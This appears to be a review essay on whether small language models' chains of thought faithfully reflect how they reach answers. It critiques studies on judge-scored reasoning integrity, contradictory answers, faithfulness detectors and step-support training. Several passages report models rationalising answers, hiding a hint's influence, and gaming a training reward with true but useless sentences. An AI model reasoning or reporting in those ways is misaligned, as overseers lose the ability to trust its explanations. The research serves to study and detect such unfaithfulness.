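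To compute this figure, a program splits each chain into steps. Three model judges (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, sizes undisclosed) score every step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong. The majority decides the score of each step, and the average over all steps is the chain's "reasoning integrity score". A chain counts as flawed if its score is below 0.8. These are the percentages of right answers with flawed chains:

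| Model | Average | HotpotQA | GSM8K | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.3 | 83.8 | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.2 | 59.4 | 59.2 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.2 | 60.5 | 44.3 | 45.8 |

The judges agreed fairly well on 500 steps (a kappa of 0.657). But Advani did not compare their scores with those of human graders, so nobody knows how often all three were wrong about the same step.

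The appendix describes a different procedure, in which judges from DeepSeek and Google give only a yes or no answer on whether a reference text fully supports the step. A true step therefore counts as flawed if the reference text doesn't mention it. This could partly explain the high figures for HotpotQA, where a model may recall true facts that are not in the reference sentences.

The 50–69% figure also depends on the 0.8 cut-off. A four-step chain with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but would pass at 0.7. A five-step chain with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes, but would count as flawed at 0.9. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, but doesn't report how the figure changed.

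Qwen had the most flawed chains, and Advani suggests that its longer chains gave it more opportunities for error. But a chain's score is averaged over its steps, so each error counts for less in a longer chain. If every step has a 10% chance of being completely wrong, 34% of four-step chains score below 0.8, but only 7% of ten-step chains do. Either Qwen's individual steps were worse, or the judges scored them more harshly.

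People who read chains by hand have found very different rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers. Wei and colleagues found that one or two of 50 right answers from LaMDA 137B on GSM8K were lucky, while Chandra and colleagues found fundamental flaws in four of ten right-answer chains from a 27B model on harder problems. Right answers with bad steps clearly occur, but the 50–69% rate comes from one set of model judges and one cut-off.

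### What kind of flaw?

Advani gives one example of a flawed chain. Asked for 15% of 80, the model writes that 80 should be multiplied by 0.2, gives the product as 12 and answers 12. The answer is right, but both steps are invalid, because 15% is 0.15, not 0.2, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, not 12. Advani mentions only the first error. No step is missing, and the problem is more than poor wording, because anyone who followed the instructions would get 16. Since the two errors cancel exactly, the model probably got 12 some other way. It may have multiplied by 0.15 but written 0.2, though we can't confirm this from the text.

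*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (size undisclosed) with a missing step. The problem, from the Putnam mathematics competition, asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude showed that n = 1 works, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but Claude didn't prove that no other value works. It also swapped the values of b and c when listing them, but this was only a slip in wording. The missing proof is a much more serious flaw, and deducting the same amount for both would understate it.

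Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in six models, none smaller than 32B. They counted only steps that the model presented as sound in its solution, and they reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% normally.

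### Retrieval and self-critique

Advani tested three possible repairs: giving the model relevant text along with the question, asking it to review its reasoning after solving the problem, and telling it to verify each step before continuing. The results are in Cohen's d, the change in the average integrity score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

Supplying text raised the score by 0.51–0.93 on HotpotQA and 0.23–0.43 on GSM8K, and made almost no difference on ARC. The self-critique prompt lowered the score by 0.14 on average, and the step-by-step verification prompt by 0.15. These two prompts lowered the score in 78% of the combinations of model and question set.

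The benefit of the text is hard to generalise. Advani calls this repair retrieval-augmented generation, which normally involves searching for relevant documents, but here the text came from the datasets. The models received the sentences that support the answer for HotpotQA and a breakdown of the solution for GSM8K. Advani acknowledges that a real search would probably help less. If the judges checked the steps against the same text, a model could also have raised its score by copying it.

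Advani thinks self-critique fails because small models only imitate reflection and invent new mistakes. That is possible, and Sinha and colleagues also found that telling models to check their running totals did not reliably help. Another possible explanation is that a review adds sentences to the output, and a judge may well mark "I have checked this and it is correct" as unsupported. The effects on the integrity score are small, and Advani doesn't report whether the answers became less accurate.

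Wrong calculations made up 60.3% of flawed steps under the ordinary prompt and 52.7% with the supplied text, while invented information rose from 25.2% to 29.7%. These are shares of a total, so they do not establish the trade-off that Advani describes. If calculation errors fell by about a quarter and the number of other errors stayed the same, the share of invented information would still rise to about 30%.

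Advani also trained a small classifier that predicts the judges' verdicts and runs about 100 times faster than the judges. It performed well on chains held back for testing. It uses a numerical summary of the text and features such as the number of steps, so it presumably can't check whether 80 × 0.2 is 12. It also learns any mistakes the judges make.

### Answers that come from guessing

On multiple-choice questions, a model can also be right without knowing the answer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked 14 models, four of them with between 4B and 9B parameters, medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy over all 14 fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. If the models had known 50.9% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, they would have scored only about 63%, so the options must have helped in other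 ways, such as by letting the models rule some out. Part of the fall may come from questions that have no single answer without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not grade the chains, so their results don't show how often the written reasons were bad.

In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5B to 70B parameters, on whether a phrase such as "play with fire" is literal or idiomatic in a given sentence. Three of the researchers labelled the same 300 chains of thought, 60 from each of five models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. They scored understanding and reasoning separately. For understanding, an accurate definition of the idiom earned 3 points, a partial one 2, and a wrong or missing one 0. For reasoning, a good analysis of the context earned 3, a passable one 2, and nonsense 0.

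The 1.5B model scored low on both, and Phelps and colleagues concluded that it got most of its right answers by chance. Its score of 0.499 on DICE, a balanced set of literal and idiomatic sentences, was also about what guessing would produce. The 7B model interpreted more idioms correctly, and the quality of its chain was a useful sign of whether its answer was right. Its reasoning scores were close to those of the larger models when it was right, but closer to those of the 1.5B model when it was wrong.

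The human readers also found errors in the answer key. They accepted 40% of the 14B model's DICE answers that had been marked wrong, but none of those from the 1.5B and 7B models. Phelps and colleagues don't report how often the three readers agreed, and the sample was small, with 15 right and 15 wrong answers per model from each of two question sets.

FLUTE tests whether a model can judge if a paraphrase of an idiom is correct. Adding definitions written by the 32B model to the prompt, to make up for the small models' lack of knowledge, raised the 1.5B model's score on FLUTE from 0.577 to 0.663 and the 7B model's from 0.812 to 0.864. The definitions made no significant difference on DICE, presumably because a definition of "play with fire" doesn't help a model decide whether the sentence describes an actual fire.

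### Plausible reasons for contradictory answers

Some problems appear only when someone compares two chains. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash (size undisclosed) whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. It correctly answered no 99% of the time, in one chain reasoning that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, while the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered no 63% of the time. In one of these chains, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

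The full test had 4,834 pairs of such questions about little-known places, people, books and films. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all questions of the same type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
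- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

These conditions exclude most contradictions that come from random sampling. GPT-4o mini (size undisclosed, perhaps about 8B) had the highest rate of contradictions, 13.49%. The rate was 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed), 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 (671B). One model that may be small isn't enough to show that small models produce these contradictions more often.

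The models may have leaned towards an answer first and then found reasons for it, or a different wording may have led them to recall different facts. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts stated, such as two release dates for the same film, and either explanation could account for these. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, which different recall can't explain.

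Ambiguous questions can also produce apparent contradictions. As the researchers removed more of these questions, contradiction rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous, which matters little for GPT-4o mini but could matter for models with very low rates.

### Why automatic measures fail on wrong answers

Someone reading a chain usually has no second one to compare it with. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested measures that work on one chain at a time against human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

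Of 1,303 chains with full labels, the annotators considered only 340 unfaithful, and only 107 of those had right answers. In the part of the data with scores for every measure, just 26 such right-answer chains came from Llama and 48 from Qwen. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where 50% is chance. The first three rows cover 633 chains from the two small models, and the last covers all 1,303:

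| Measure | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of deleting a step (reversed) | 65% | 67% | 53% |
| Shifts in the answer as the chain grows (reversed) | 63% | 66% | 48% |
| Number of unsupported steps | 57% | 63% | 54% |
| Model judge (GPT-4o mini) | 78% | 83% | 68% |

None of the first three measures was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, but the uncertainty is large enough that they might have a small effect.

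The first measure deletes one step at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. Among right answers, the average change was 0.230 for faithful chains and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. A large change was expected to indicate a faithful chain, because the answer depends on the step, so Angdembay and colleagues reversed the scale. They argue that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, so its answer barely changes, while a model justifying an answer it could not work out cannot fill in the step.

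This would also explain why the measure fails on wrong answers. The model usually couldn't solve those problems whether its chain was faithful or not, and the average changes were almost the same (0.371 and 0.397). The measure apparently reflects how easily the model can do without a step. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that models depend less on their steps when problems are easier.

Longer chains have more unsupported steps, so the count partly reflects length. The share of steps that are unsupported, which adjusts for length, was no better than chance even on right answers.

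The figures for all answers together can also mislead. Annotators labelled 45% of chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. A test that only checked whether the answer was wrong would therefore score 70% in the table's terms, higher than any measure except the model judge. The annotators may have known which answers were wrong, which could have influenced their labels. The numbers also depend on the version of the data. Chains with wrong answers make up 69% of the unfaithful chains in the release that Angdembay and colleagues used, but 52% according to the benchmark's own paper.

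On wrong answers, a probe trained on the small model's activations distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains for Llama (67%) but not reliably for Qwen. On right answers, only Qwen's probe was statistically reliable (70%). Probes trained on right answers failed on wrong ones, and vice versa.

Because few labelled cases exist, researchers may create more by telling a model to justify a given answer. Probes recognised chains produced this way in all seven models tested, but for Llama and Qwen the same probes did not transfer to chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Detectors that do well on such artificial examples may therefore fail on real ones.

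### Training models to write supported steps

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tried to train small reasoning models to write better steps. They gave the models a passage and a question about it, and called a step faithful if the passage supported it. A step can meet that definition without having produced the answer, so "supported" is a clearer word.

Before training, the source passages supported the models' answers much more often than their chains. On questions about news articles, a Qwen3 32B judge found that the passage supported 92.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's answers, but supported every sentence in only 28.4% of its chains. For a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 67.4% and 6.0%. Some of the unsupported sentences were harmless transitions. Counting only the sentences most relevant to the answer raised the figures for chains to 52.9%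 and 39.1%.

Their training method, FaithRL, uses a small checking model to compare each sentence with the passage. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL cuts the chain there and lets the model continue from the last supported sentence. If the final answer is right, FaithRL rewards each supported sentence and penalizes each unsupported one. If the answer is wrong, it penalizes the whole chain. The models learned to collect rewards by writing true but useless sentences, so the researchers added penalties for repetition.

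These are averages over five question sets. Answer accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and a model judge assessed whether the passage supported the answer:

| Model | Training | Answer accuracy | Answers supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 44.9 | 66.2% |
| | Reward for answers only | 38.7 | 77.3% |
| | FaithRL | 62.3 | 79.8% |
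| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 60.2 | 81.3% |
| | Reward for answers only | 63.7 | 80.0% |
| | FaithRL | 65.1 | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 69.3 | 90.1% |
| | Reward for answers only | 69.9 | 81.8% |
| | FaithRL | 73.7 | 91.5% |

Nie and colleagues report average gains of 7.29% in accuracy and 1.73% in support over the best competing method, which appear to be relative increases. Support rose by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points over the best competing method. The chains improved more. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in chains that reached correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the distilled model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3 1.7B.

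Rewarding only right answers made the distilled model's chains less well supported during training. *GRACE* (2026), which introduces a set of chains with labels for each step, reports a similar result for Qwen3 1.7B. The model's answers improved, but its average support score per step fell from 67.7 to 63.6 with one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 with another. Adding a reward for supported steps improved both support and answers in the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models.

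Nie and colleagues also argue that unsupported sentences are harmful even when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 (size undisclosed) turn such sentences into new questions, and Qwen3 1.7B gave unsupported answers 48.8% of the time. But for each original question, they wrote five new ones and kept the one that produced the most errors. They also didn't test questions based on supported sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure rate comes from the unsupported ones.

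### What a grade cannot show

A grader can find a wrong multiplication, a gap in a proof or a claim that a passage doesn't support. But a grader can't tell from the text what caused the answer, because different processes can produce the same text. In one of Angdembay and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra question. When the prompt suggested B, the correct answer, the model wrote a derivation of B that a grader would give full marks, but it didn't mention the suggestion.

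Even this example doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the new answer. Angdembay and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, and when they asked Llama such questions again without a hint, it got 59% of them right. To establish the cause, they would have to compare many answers with and without the hint.

Lanham and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning didn't necessarily cause its answer just because the model wrote the reasoning first. They add that reasons written after the model has settled on an answer could still be the true reasons for it.

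Training on grades can make the problem worse. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites work by Chua and Evans on reward models, which score outputs during training. When the reward models scored the whole chain, the trained models preferred responses that hid the influence of a hint. A grader who sees only the text may reward the less honest chain, because three good scientific reasons for C look better than "the professor chose C".

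Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using chains of thought to reject answers, not to certify them. If a chain claims that 80 × 0.2 is 12, a reader has good reason to check the answer, whatever caused the error. When every step is right, the reader can rely on the argument itself but can't tell whether the model would have given a different answer if the prompt had suggested one.
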